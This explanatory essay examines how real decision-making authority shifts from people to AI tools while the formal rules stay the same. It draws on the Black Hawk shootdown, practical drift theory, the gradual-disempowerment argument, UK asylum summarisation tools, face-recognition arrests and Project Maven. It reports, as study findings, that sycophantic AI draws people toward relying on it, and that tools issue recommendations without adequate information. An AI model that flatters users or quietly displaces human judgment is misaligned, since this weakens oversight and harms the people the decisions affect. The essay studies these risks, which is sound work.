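Several studies concern AI in people's private lives. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up on a five-week experiment, examining problematic use among its participants a year later. During the five weeks, people assigned to use AI for social and emotional purposes had not reported becoming more dependent on it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with different kinds of AI or with none. Compared with people who talked to a neutral AI, those who talked to a flattering one became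 more inclined to seek its advice relative to that of friends and family. The researchers linked this shift to feeling understood by the AI, not to increased certainty. These results provide little evidence about how an officer reviewing claims would use AI.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for a month as they discussed possible misinformation with an AI. Participants' agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% on the researchers' measure, while their independent thinking stayed at around 7%. But their questioning also rose, from 12.8% to 17.7% by the second week, before slipping to 15.6%. More agreement might also be reasonable if the AI was usually right.

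The experiment in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) recorded checking directly, but only over three rounds of questions. Participants could find an answer by watching the relevant part of a video or by asking an AI. Between the first and third rounds, the number who watched that part without asking the AI fell by 10% for short videos and 6% for long ones. The number who asked the AI without watching that part rose by 15% for short videos and 17% for long ones.

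The Norwegian colonoscopy trial followed the same professionals for longer than any of these, but it measured how well they worked without AI, not whether they caught the AI's mistakes. None of these experiments gave workers the same advisory tool for months and recorded how often they opened the original file. The claim that checking declines over months therefore rests on short experiments, plausible reasoning and what people report from their workplaces.

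### People also reject good advice

Some people underuse a tool. The AI in the Norwegian trial did not help the experienced endoscopists find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and false alarms could be exhausting.

People can also tire of a tool within a day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* analysed 1,700 procedures at a Montreal hospital. With AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate barely changed, from 39.4% to 40.9%, so AI no longer gave an advantage in the later procedures. This is consistent with doctors starting to ignore the alerts, although detection rates do not measure attention.

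People sometimes reject a tool's advice for good reason. In the video experiment, some participants had an AI that gave deceptive answers. For short videos, 15.7% of them asked the AI and then checked its answer against the video, compared with 7.9% of those with a helpful AI. Those who checked the deceptive AI's answers had noticed that something was wrong, but they were a minority.

The strongest evidence that people can catch a tool's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in the United States. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the system show wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require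 a supervisor's approval.

These were real decisions by experienced staff, so the result is hard to dismiss as a laboratory effect. But call screeners also see the caller's allegation and can check the score against it. An insurance officer who reads only the tool's summary has much less information for recognizing a wrong recommendation.

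## Why do organisations let the shift happen?

Organisations let authority shift to a tool mainly because each step saves time or money, seems to work, and is too small to need anyone's approval. An insurance manager who sees officers clearing claims faster has no obvious reason to ask whether they still open the files. Often nobody sees the whole process, so one team can drop a check that another team still relies on. Researchers learned much of this from accidents that did not involve AI, including one over northern Iraq in 1994.

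### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation, which protected Kurds in northern Iraq and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. One AWACS radar plane was controlling both flights.

Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, introduced the term "practical drift" in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000) to explain the accident. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, says he had also been a victim of friendly fire.

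The written rules included several safeguards. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other aircraft entered, and fighter pilots who met an unidentified aircraft had to report it to an officer aboard the AWACS, who could stop an attack. Leveson, Allen and Storey add in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that aircraft entering the zone had to change their radio frequency and identification code, and that a second controller aboard the AWACS was then supposed to take over from the one who handled traffic on the way there.

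Over the years, each unit adapted these rules to its own work. The helicopters often flew to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, so they had an official exception that let them enter it before the fighters. Nobody told the fighter pilots about the exception. The helicopters also stayed on their original radio frequency. The operation's commander understood this to be a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios.

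The AWACS crews had no written guidance on helicopters and left them with the first controller, probably because two handovers for a short trip across the border seemed a waste of effort. The leader of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' schedules because F-16s sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron never flew low missions, and its leader did not ask for the schedules. The operation's commander flew with the F-16s, saw the schedules at their briefings and assumed that every squadron had them.

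On the day of the accident, the helicopters flew on from Zakhu to Irbil, deep inside the zone. The controller did not recognise the code name for their destination and thought they would stay near the border. Mountains then hid the helicopters from radar. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown aircraft, but nobody aboard the AWACS warned them that friendly helicopters were in the area. Each pilot made one fast pass. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters, partly because they carried extra fuel tanks that did not appear in the pilots' training photographs.

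Most of these adaptations were reasonable while helicopters and fighters kept out of each other's way. *The social process of escalation*, a paper on crisis management, summarises Snook's argument that behaviour that made sense locally in normal conditions caused a failure once the units became tightly coupled, meaning that what one did immediately affected the others.

Drift explains the missing handover and schedules better than it explains the F-15 pilots' rush to shoot. Leveson and colleagues reject Snook's suggestion that a broken computer terminal prevented the handover between controllers, because the crews did not normally hand helicopters over. Officials told GAO that the F-15 pilots had no need to hurry, and that their rivalry with the F-16 pilots had become unusually intense. A week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an interception,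 and a senior officer had then reminded pilots of their duty to report.

### The four phases of practical drift

Snook describes drift as a cycle of four phases, which *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) explains in detail. The phases differ in how closely the units depend on each other and in whether people follow the written rules or do what the task seems to require.

In the first phase, "designed", planners write rules for the worst case, when every unit depends on the others. In the second, "engineered", people follow those rules in ordinary conditions, where many of the steps seem pointless. This is unstable because people have to choose between following the manual and getting the work done. In the third phase, "applied", they have settled on their own methods, which suit everyday work and become more of a habit with each day without an accident. In the last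 phase, "failed", an unusual event makes the units depend on each other again. Each unit assumes that the others are following the written rules, though it no longer follows them itself.

Suppose the insurance company also has a fraud team, which treats an officer's signature as proof that somebody read the file. The officers have stopped reading files because they expect the fraud team to catch anything serious. Both habits work for ordinary claims, but when the tool does not recognise a new kind of fraud, each team relies on a check the other has stopped making.

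After a failure, organisations tend to add rules. Bisbey argues that this widens the gap between the rules and everyday work, and so restarts the cycle. But some corrections address the actual problem. Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily orders for all aircraft, according to GAO.

### Cost pressure and familiar warnings

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen studied what pushes practice away from the rules. In his 1997 model, which *Rasmussen and practical drift* summarises, an organisation works within three limits. It fails financially if it produces too little, its staff cannot cope if the workload is too high, and it has accidents if it takes too much risk. Managers move away from the first limit by cutting costs, and workers move away from the second by saving effort. Both pressures push the work towards the third limit, which is hard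 to locate until an accident happens.

In the insurance office, the manager can see the cost of each claim and the officers can feel their workload. Wrong decisions are harder to see, especially if the people affected do not complain. If the tool reduces costs and workload, everyone in the office has an immediate reason to rely on it more, and nothing they see each day discourages them.

People may not react even when there are warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. The seals had been damaged on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Because no accident followed, engineers and managers came to see the damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. An insurance office would do the same if its audits found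 three wrongly refused claims every month and managers came to regard three as normal.

Rasmussen's theory identifies the pressures that change how people work, Vaughan's explains how people stop seeing a known problem as a problem, and Snook's shows how changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. NASA managers signed waivers that allowed the shuttle to keep flying, so there was a record of their decisions. The AWACS crews, by contrast, seem to have changed their handovers without anyone approving it, which is closer to what happens when officers gradually stop opening files.

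Drift also differs from a plan carried out in small steps to avoid opposition, which *Rasmussen and practical drift* calls incrementalism or "creeping normality". The paper treats drift as a by-product of people adapting to their work. A company that intends to automate its claims decisions, and does so slowly so that staff will not object, has made a decision and kept it quiet, though to a claims officer this can look the same as drift.

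### Drift can be an improvement

Departing from procedure is often right. *Integrated System Design* describes Bigley and Roberts's field study of a large US fire department, where firefighters improvised with tools, rules and routines. A crew may have to use the equipment on its truck in an unusual way. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that drift is normally "a drift to success", because people gradually learn to handle uncertainty.

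The written procedure may also be wrong. *Procedural Drift* (Baron, 2018) reports research on aircraft maintenance by Barbara Kanki and colleagues at NASA, who found that errors involving documents played a part in 44% to 73% of maintenance mistakes. In the 458 mechanics' reports they examined, the most common fault in the documents was missing information, at 48%.

Two crashes of the same type of small airliner in 2003 show both sides of the argument. Before the Colgan Air crash, mechanics left the elevator trim system reversed, as a wrong drawing in the maintenance manual would have led them to do. Both pilots died. Before the Air Midwest crash, a mechanic skipped steps that seemed unnecessary when adjusting the elevator controls. The plane was also overloaded, and all 21 people aboard died.

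In both cases, a test of the controls after the work would have revealed the mistake, but nobody did one. Checking the result mattered more than whether the mechanic followed the manual. An office can apply the same standard to an AI tool. If officers stop filling in a form that duplicates another, and a sample of claims shows no increase in mistakes, the office should change the manual. If they stop reading files and nobody checks a sample, a year without complaints is poor evidence that the new method works.

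The theory calls for some caution because Bisbey found little direct research on practical drift, and most of what researchers knew about it came from studying accidents afterwards. Investigators who look for departures from procedure will nearly always find some. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, points out that there may be just as many departures before safe outcomes as before accidents. The theories help explain how an organisation can lose control without noticing, but we cannot use them to predict which offices will do so.

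### A model of who really decides

Aghion and Tirole also show how to calculate shifts in control. In their model, a superior has the right to choose a project and a subordinate investigates the options. The superior learns which project is best with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Each person's probability depends on their own effort.

A superior who is informed chooses the project, and one who is not approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore decides when the superior is uninformed and the subordinate is informed. If the superior is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, this happens with probability (1 − E)e.

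Suppose a claims officer studies 80% of claims well enough to reach an independent view (E = 0.8) and has an adviser who knows the answer half the time (e = 0.5). The adviser decides (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.10 of the claims, or 100 out of 1,000. Some years later, the officer has less time and E has fallen to 0.2, while a tool has replaced the adviser and e has risen to 0.95. The tool decides (1 − 0.2) × 0.95 = 0.76 of the claims, or 760 out of 1,000, although the officer still has the formal right to decide all of them.

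The officer's loss of knowledge accounts for more of this change than the quality of the tool. The adviser's share would have risen from 10% to 19% if only the tool's quality had changed, and to 40% if only the officer's knowledge had changed.

The model also explains why E falls. Let B be what the best project is worth to the superior, and α the average share of B that the superior gets from the subordinate's favourite. A superior who learns nothing can expect αeB from approving proposals, so the gain from becoming informed is (1 − αe)B. If α is 0.9, this gain is 55% of B when e is 0.5, but only 14.5% when e is 0.95. A superior with a better adviser therefore has less reason to study the matter, even when the adviser's preferences are no closer to the superior's own.

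Overload makes a superior even less likely to be informed, because becoming informed takes more effort. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-designed organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has little reason to investigate, so a busy superior who rarely interferes gets more initiative from staff. The organisation gets better proposals in exchange for some loss of control.

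### How a tool differs from a human adviser

An AI tool does not work harder because its user interferes less. Leaving the tool alone still saves staff time, but the organisation does not gain the extra initiative that, in the model, partly makes up for the loss of control. The case for tolerating an overloaded reviewer is therefore weaker when the adviser is software.

In the model, a subordinate who doesn't know the answer admits it, because recommending a project at random could turn out badly for both sides. A claims tool, however, may fill in a recommendation for every claim, even when it lacks the necessary information. If the officer approves the recommendation whenever they haven't found the answer themselves, the tool's share is 1 − E. In the example that is 80%, made up of the 76% where the tool has the necessary information and the 4% where it doesn't.

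Human advisers may favour projects that help their careers, and an AI tool may have biases from the way its vendor trained it. An officer who has worked with a colleague for years may know that colleague's biases, but a tool's biases are harder to learn, particularly if the vendor keeps changing the tool.

The formula may also understate the tool's control, because it treats the superior's knowledge as independent of the subordinate's. An officer who decides a claim after reading the tool's summary seems informed, and the model would count that claim as the officer's. But if the summary left out a letter explaining why the claim was late, the tool has largely determined the outcome.

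### Staffing and targets

Staffing plans can make a temporary habit permanent. Checking the insurance office's 200 monthly claims carefully takes 50 hours, or 15 minutes per claim. Officers who trust the tool may spend only five minutes on each, which takes about 17 hours a month. A manager who sees the lower figure may then move an officer to another department and budget for 17 hours a month the next year. An officer who later becomes suspicious of the tool cannot go back to checking every claim carefully, because the remaining staff have time for only about a third of them.

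The manager's decision was about staffing. The budget depends on officers accepting most of the tool's recommendations without a careful check, but nothing in it would record that the tool now decides most claims. In the model, E fell because of a habit, and the budget then prevents it from rising.

Some employers enforce reliance on a tool directly, as the chain in *From Tool to Agent* did with its weekly visits. A target for the number of cases closed can also lead staff in any office to rely on a tool, even if the target doesn't mention it.

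Cuts can also remove the people who would have noticed a problem. The US military was shrinking in 1994 while taking on more operations, and the AWACS crew had completed only one of the two required simulator sessions. Leveson and colleagues also found that a reorganisation in Iraq had eliminated the job of coordinating between the army's helicopters and the air force. Nobody updated the operations plan or gave the work to someone else.

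### Updates from the vendor

Leveson and colleagues call this kind of mismatch asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes while the parts that depend on it stay the same. Software updates can easily cause it. An organisation may have lawyers, security staff and managers examine a tool before buying it, then treat updates as routine maintenance. If an update adds a recommendation to a tool that previously only summarised files, the technical staff who install it may check only that it works. Rewriting the claims manual is not their job, and the people responsible for the manual may not know about the update. Changing a default setting in a coding agent can have a similar effect.

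The tool's advice can change even if the screen looks the same. The summarising models that Lee and colleagues tested leaned in different directions, and the two versions of Llama that Park tested differed in how readily they changed a recommendation. Neither experiment studied a real workplace update, but a vendor could cause either kind of change by replacing one model with another, without its customers altering anything.

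An update can still be worthwhile, since it may correct mistakes or give staff better information. But the organisation is wrong to assume that its earlier approval covers the updated product.

### Tools that nobody approved

Staff can also bring in a tool themselves. An officer with a long file can paste the documents into a free chatbot, ask for a recommendation and copy the reasons into the official form. The organisation's records then show a decision with written reasons and no sign of a tool. A manager impressed by the officer's speed may raise the target for everyone else, which gives colleagues a reason to use a chatbot too.

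Aircraft mechanics were working around official procedures long before chatbots. Baron describes "black books", in which mechanics keep their own versions of the procedures, sometimes because the manual is wrong but more often because their way is quicker. Mechanics often deny that the books exist. Unapproved AI use is also hard to document, because the people who know most about it may get into trouble for describing it.

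*Resume-ing Control* describes a recruiting team that scored candidates with an AI-written rubric nobody had reviewed. When one person uses AI to save time, even with an approved tool, they can change the criteria for a whole group of applicants before any manager sees the result.

A ban may not solve the problem if the workload stays the same. Staff who can meet their targets only by using a chatbot have a strong reason to keep using it in secret. The organisation would then know even less about how its decisions are made than if it had allowed the tool.

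### Could these shifts add up across society?

One office losing control of its claims decisions is a limited problem, but in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that similar shifts across many institutions could eventually leave humanity with little influence over its future. This would not require any AI system to seize power or suddenly become more capable.

One argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today because people can influence them. People do this deliberately when they vote and choose what to buy, but they also have influence because these systems need their work and thought. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and productive, and an employer that treats staff badly enough may lose them. If AI replaces most of that work, both kinds of influence weaken. A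 state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens.

Competition drives the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to those that let AI decide faster and better. Managers who dislike the change may have to accept it or go out of business. Companies and workers would also invest less in skills that they expect AI to replace, which would make it harder to return to human decisions later. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, E would fall in many organisations at once, and fewer people would be able to raise it again.

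Normally one system can correct another, as when a government regulates an industry. But companies that profit from AI can spend money to influence politics and public opinion, so a loss of control in one system may spread to the rest. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of control could be irreversible and might even lead to human extinction. They also say nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for preventing it.

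Competition can also encourage careful oversight, because it punishes bad decisions. An insurer whose tool refuses valid claims may lose customers and lawsuits. This pressure works best where mistakes are visible and expensive to the company that makes them. It offers less protection to a housing applicant, who cannot take the application to another city office. It also may not encourage oversight if the AI's decisions really are better for the company, which is the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues most.

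People can also take control back. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior makes more effort to become informed when more is at stake. The Home Office withdrew its algorithm for sorting visa applications when campaigners threatened legal action, and the US military changed its procedures within a day of the shootdown, which killed 26 people. But a slow loss of influence might not produce a similar event that makes people act, and by the time they tried to, they might lack the knowledge to act well.

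*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and another gradual scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, institutions would have more time to adapt and some human work would remain necessary, but the speed of recent progress makes it risky to count on a stall. A stronger form of the objection is that better AI does not by itself oblige a court or parliament to give up decisions. Laws can reserve those decisions for people even when a machine would be cheaper. However, the housing office had such a rule, and its caseworkers still ended up signing what the tool proposed.

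Evidence from single workplaces, such as claims offices, shows that real authority can move while the formal rules stay the same. It does not establish whether the same would happen across a whole economy. For that, Kulveit and colleagues also have to show that losses of human authority in different institutions reinforce each other faster than people can correct them. They support this claim by reasoning about incentives, and nobody has yet observed the whole process.

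## What happened in government offices, policing and military targeting?

British asylum caseworkers, American detectives and US military targeting officers all use AI tools under written rules that leave the decision to a person. In each setting the tool considerably influences the outcome. It is much harder to tell whether that influence grew gradually, because hardly anyone recorded how staff used the tools at first.

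### The UK's asylum tools

The Home Office began testing two AI tools for asylum caseworkers in 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses claimants' interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search is a chat window that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Both tools run on a language model from OpenAI, and neither recommends whether to grant or refuse asylum.

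In the pilots, caseworkers who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Those with the search tool spent 37 minutes less per case on country research. The caseworkers logged these times themselves, and the department chose the units because they were available, so the savings are rough estimates.

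Technical specialists checked every summary in the pilot before a caseworker used it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The department later reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. This is reassuring about summaries that a specialist has approved, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a caseworker received one of the faulty 9%.

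The evaluation states that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from the minister then responsible, adds that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Anyone who uses the search tool is also supposed to open the full policy note. But the evaluation describes no technical barrier to reading only the summary, so these rules depend on staff having the time and inclination to follow them.

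Government Transformation's *Second AI tool for asylum caseworkers to be rolled out this month* reported that the search tool had no standing operating procedure of its own, although caseworkers received training before getting access.

#### What changed after the pilots

The search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025, and the summarising tool went live on 27 April 2026. Three days before the launch, an MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence, that quality checks cover whether they considered every document, and that the department was setting up ways to report errors. Norris did not mention anyone checking summaries before caseworkers used them, as the specialists had done in the pilot.

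Specialists checked a sample of the summaries afterwards. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the results from documents that the department disclosed. Of the 203 summaries checked, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of those failed again, which is 15% of the original sample.

Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the comparison is not straightforward. In the later checks, a summary failed if specialists thought it was no use for getting to know a case or scored its consistency at 2 or below, so some of the 45 may have been accurate but unhelpful. The campaigners who obtained the figures treat the higher rates as a sign that the tool performs worse in general use.

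The later test was also more lenient about omissions than the pilot, which had counted missing information as a fault. Specialists scored whether a summary had left out the most important facts, but as Illingworth points out, a low score on this could not make the summary fail. Omissions are the kind of error that changed judgements in Lee and colleagues' experiment on company reports. A caseworker who reads only the summary cannot notice them, and claimants, who might, do not see the summary.

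Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, estimates that specialists checked just 0.3% of the tool's summaries between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth explains that the estimate instead compares the 203 summaries checked with the department's average caseload of 17,515 a month, or about 70,000 cases over the four months.

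The true share of summaries that specialists checked is probably higher. The tool went live at the end of April, so by the end of July it had been in general use for only about three months. The figure of 70,000 is also more than the number of people waiting for an initial decision, which had fallen below 50,000 the previous November. If the tool had produced 20,000 summaries, specialists would have checked 1%. Even then, at the lower failure rate of 15%, caseworkers would have received roughly 3,000 faulty summaries, and specialists would have identified 30.

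In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that expert testing of the search tool "continues". By August it had stopped, according to a letter from Norris's successor, Anna Turley, described in the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Caseworkers can still report errors to a dedicated inbox. Illingworth found that the summarising tool's inbox received seven reports in four months, which could mean that the tool made few errors or that caseworkers rarely noticed or reported them.

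#### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

Nobody outside the department knows how often caseworkers read the whole transcript. Illingworth argues that the 23-minute saving is evidence that they read less, since the minutes saved had been spent reviewing the transcript. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a caseworker who already knows the outline of a claim can find the important passages faster, and some people in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Others said it saved them little time because it gave no references to the transcript. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot simple, but their absence also made it harder to check a doubtful sentence in the summary.

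Asylum caseworkers' working conditions encourage skimming. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports on an inspection in the second half of 2025, before the summarising tool went into general use. Of 252 caseworkers who answered a survey, 211 said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and five said they prioritised quality. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target. Caseworkers typically left the job after about 11 months, so many of those checking a summary against a transcript would have had little experience with either.

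In Tuckett's figures, however, the share of sampled decisions that the department's assessors rated satisfactory rose from 45% in the year to March 2024 to 54% in the year to October 2025, as the search tool was coming into use. These figures do not show that AI made decisions worse. The target was 75%, which the department had met or narrowly missed in 2019 and 2020. Quality was a problem long before the AI tools, and Tuckett attributes the problem to rushed recruitment, short training and pressure to clear the backlog.

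The clearest case of staff going beyond the written rules comes from the same inspection. The Home Office does not allow caseworkers to use Copilot, Microsoft's general AI assistant, for asylum interviews or decisions. Inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in both interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. In the survey, 38 caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones, though the published table does not show which tools or whether the use was improper.

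An asylum decision letter explains why a claim succeeds or fails, so a chatbot that drafts one does much more than summarise. The Home Office may soon provide its own tool for this. In December 2025, Norris told Parliament that an "asylum letter writing assistant" was in development. If the department introduces it, a caseworker could use one tool to summarise the interview, another to summarise the country policy and a third to draft the letter, each introduced as an aid to a human decision.

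#### How the figures came out, and the department's answer

The Home Office published its pilot evaluation voluntarily. The later figures came out because Open Rights Group spent six months asking for them, working with two MPs who tabled eleven written questions. Illingworth counts ten freedom of information requests, five of which the department refused on grounds of cost. Neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms. The department says that development began before registration became mandatory, and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

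Asylum claimants do not learn that a caseworker has used the Home Office's AI tools, so they have no particular reason to ask for a correction. In July 2026, a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. WIRED reported the case without saying whether either official tool was involved, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

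The department told WIRED that trained caseworkers make asylum decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims". It said it regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it chooses its next inspections, but would not confirm that it is considering an inspection of the tools.

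The department's statement is correct about formal authority. Real authority would depend on how much of what a caseworker knows about a claim now comes from the summary, which the statement does not address.

There is good evidence that the department checks the tools' output less than it used to. Specialists approved every summary during the pilot, but looked at only a small sample after the roll-out. Somebody must have approved a roll-out without the pilot's safeguard, so this was not practical drift in Snook's sense. It would be drift if caseworkers had gradually stopped reading transcripts, but the evidence for that is only circumstantial.

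Some of the evidence suggests that caseworkers are not simply signing off summaries, which should have made them faster. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's account of the campaigners' analysis, the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 has averaged about 42% less than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. Changes in staffing or a harder mix of cases could hide a gain in speed, so these totals are not conclusive.

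### Police use of face recognition

Face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs such as police mugshots, and lists the most similar faces. Detectives first use it to get a name to look into. Many US police departments have a written rule that a match is only a lead, and officers are supposed to find other evidence before they arrest anyone.

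*Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, Kashmir Hill's 2020 article in the New York Times, describes how a lead from a face search turned into the arrest of Robert Williams. After a man stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, the Michigan State Police searched for the thief's face using a still from the shop's video. The search returned Williams's old driving-licence photograph. The document sent to Detroit's detectives stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and not grounds for arrest.

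The detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the same video. Williams was not the man in the video, but officers arrested him at home in January 2020, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours.

On paper the detectives had followed the rule, because they had a match and a witness. But the witness's evidence depended on the match. The software searches a very large database for the face most like the suspect's, so if the culprit is not in the database, it tends to return an innocent person who looks like him. Anyone who then compares that person with the video is likely to see the resemblance too. Independent evidence would have to come from something other than the person's face, such as fingerprints, phone records or an alibi.

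For the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025), Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer examined police records from 23 departments that had kept detailed accounts of their use of face recognition. Fifteen of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence connecting those people to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

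The reporters also reviewed the eight U.S. cases publicly known at the time in which police wrongly arrested someone after a face recognition match. In most of them, police could probably have ruled the person out by checking an alibi, comparing tattoos or doing other ordinary police work. Eight is a small number for such a widely used technology, but it is a minimum, because many departments keep no detailed records and defendants often do not learn that police used face recognition, so they have no reason to challenge it.

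Similar arrests have continued. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert Williams, in April 2025 after a face recognition search and a photo line-up. The New York Times reported that he was eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and that his phone had been miles from the scene. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to link her to a bank fraud. News outlets reported in March 2026 that her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

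Police departments have mostly answered that the software does not make arrests. New York's department said it never arrests anyone on a match alone. That is consistent with Trevis Williams's case, in which the victim had also picked him out. Detroit went further when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024. It paid $300,000 and barred officers from arresting anyone based only on a match, or on a line-up that directly follows one. It also agreed to review its cases back to 2017, when it began using the technology.

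These records are strong evidence that practice differs from the written rule, but much weaker evidence that practice changed gradually, because the reporters did not compare how often officers corroborated their matches from year to year. The search that led to Robert Williams took place within about two years of Detroit's first use of face recognition, so some officers may have treated matches as identifications almost from the start rather than drifting into it. To find out, a department would have to review its old files in date order and record what other evidence officers had before each arrest.

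### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up the project in a memo that directed it to use AI to process drone footage in the campaign against Islamic State. The software marked objects such as vehicles and people, and analysts decided what they meant.

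The project later grew into the Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, which puts detections from drones, satellites and other sources on one map. An officer can turn a detection into a proposed target, pass it to others for approval and match it with an available weapon. The software at first only helped collect and analyse information, but it now also helps officers choose what to attack.

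Emelia Probasco studied one of the system's main users, the army's 18th Airborne Corps, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that about 20 people using the system could do targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure of 20 comes from exercises, so the saving in combat could be smaller. The corps also aimed to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

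One targeting officer told Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, for *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. At those rates, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. Some of the time saved must come from not having to gather information from separate systems, which need not make decisions worse. But the officer also has less time to notice mistakes, and Manson reported that the software made many. It correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers, and its accuracy fell below 30% in snow.

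These accuracy figures are old, and the system has since gained language models. In March 2026, the Washington Post reported that Maven, working with Anthropic's Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets for the US campaign in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A ranking like this affects which targets officers consider first, much as a claims tool affects which claims get a close look.

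Military officers have openly described the system to researchers and reporters, often with pride in its speed, although details of particular strikes usually come from unnamed sources. They have answered concerns about control in much the same way over time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

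#### Why the policy on autonomous weapons does not apply

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The directive, which it revised in 2023, requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

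The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Maven does not fire anything, and a person approves each target, so it falls outside this definition. The 2023 version also explicitly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons.

A missile fired at a target that Maven proposed may be covered as a semi-autonomous weapon, meaning one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. But the directive does not address how the operator chose the target, how long they spent or whether they saw anything beyond the software's proposal, so an officer who accepts a target in 45 seconds has selected it just as much as one who studies it for an hour.

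Drawing the line there means that a tool can take over much of the work of choosing targets without triggering the reviews that the department designed for machines that choose targets. There is still a reasonable case for it. Commanders have always relied on intelligence prepared by others, and a directive that covered everything that informs a strike would include maps and weather forecasts. The law of war also applies regardless of how an officer chooses a target, and it requires feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians.

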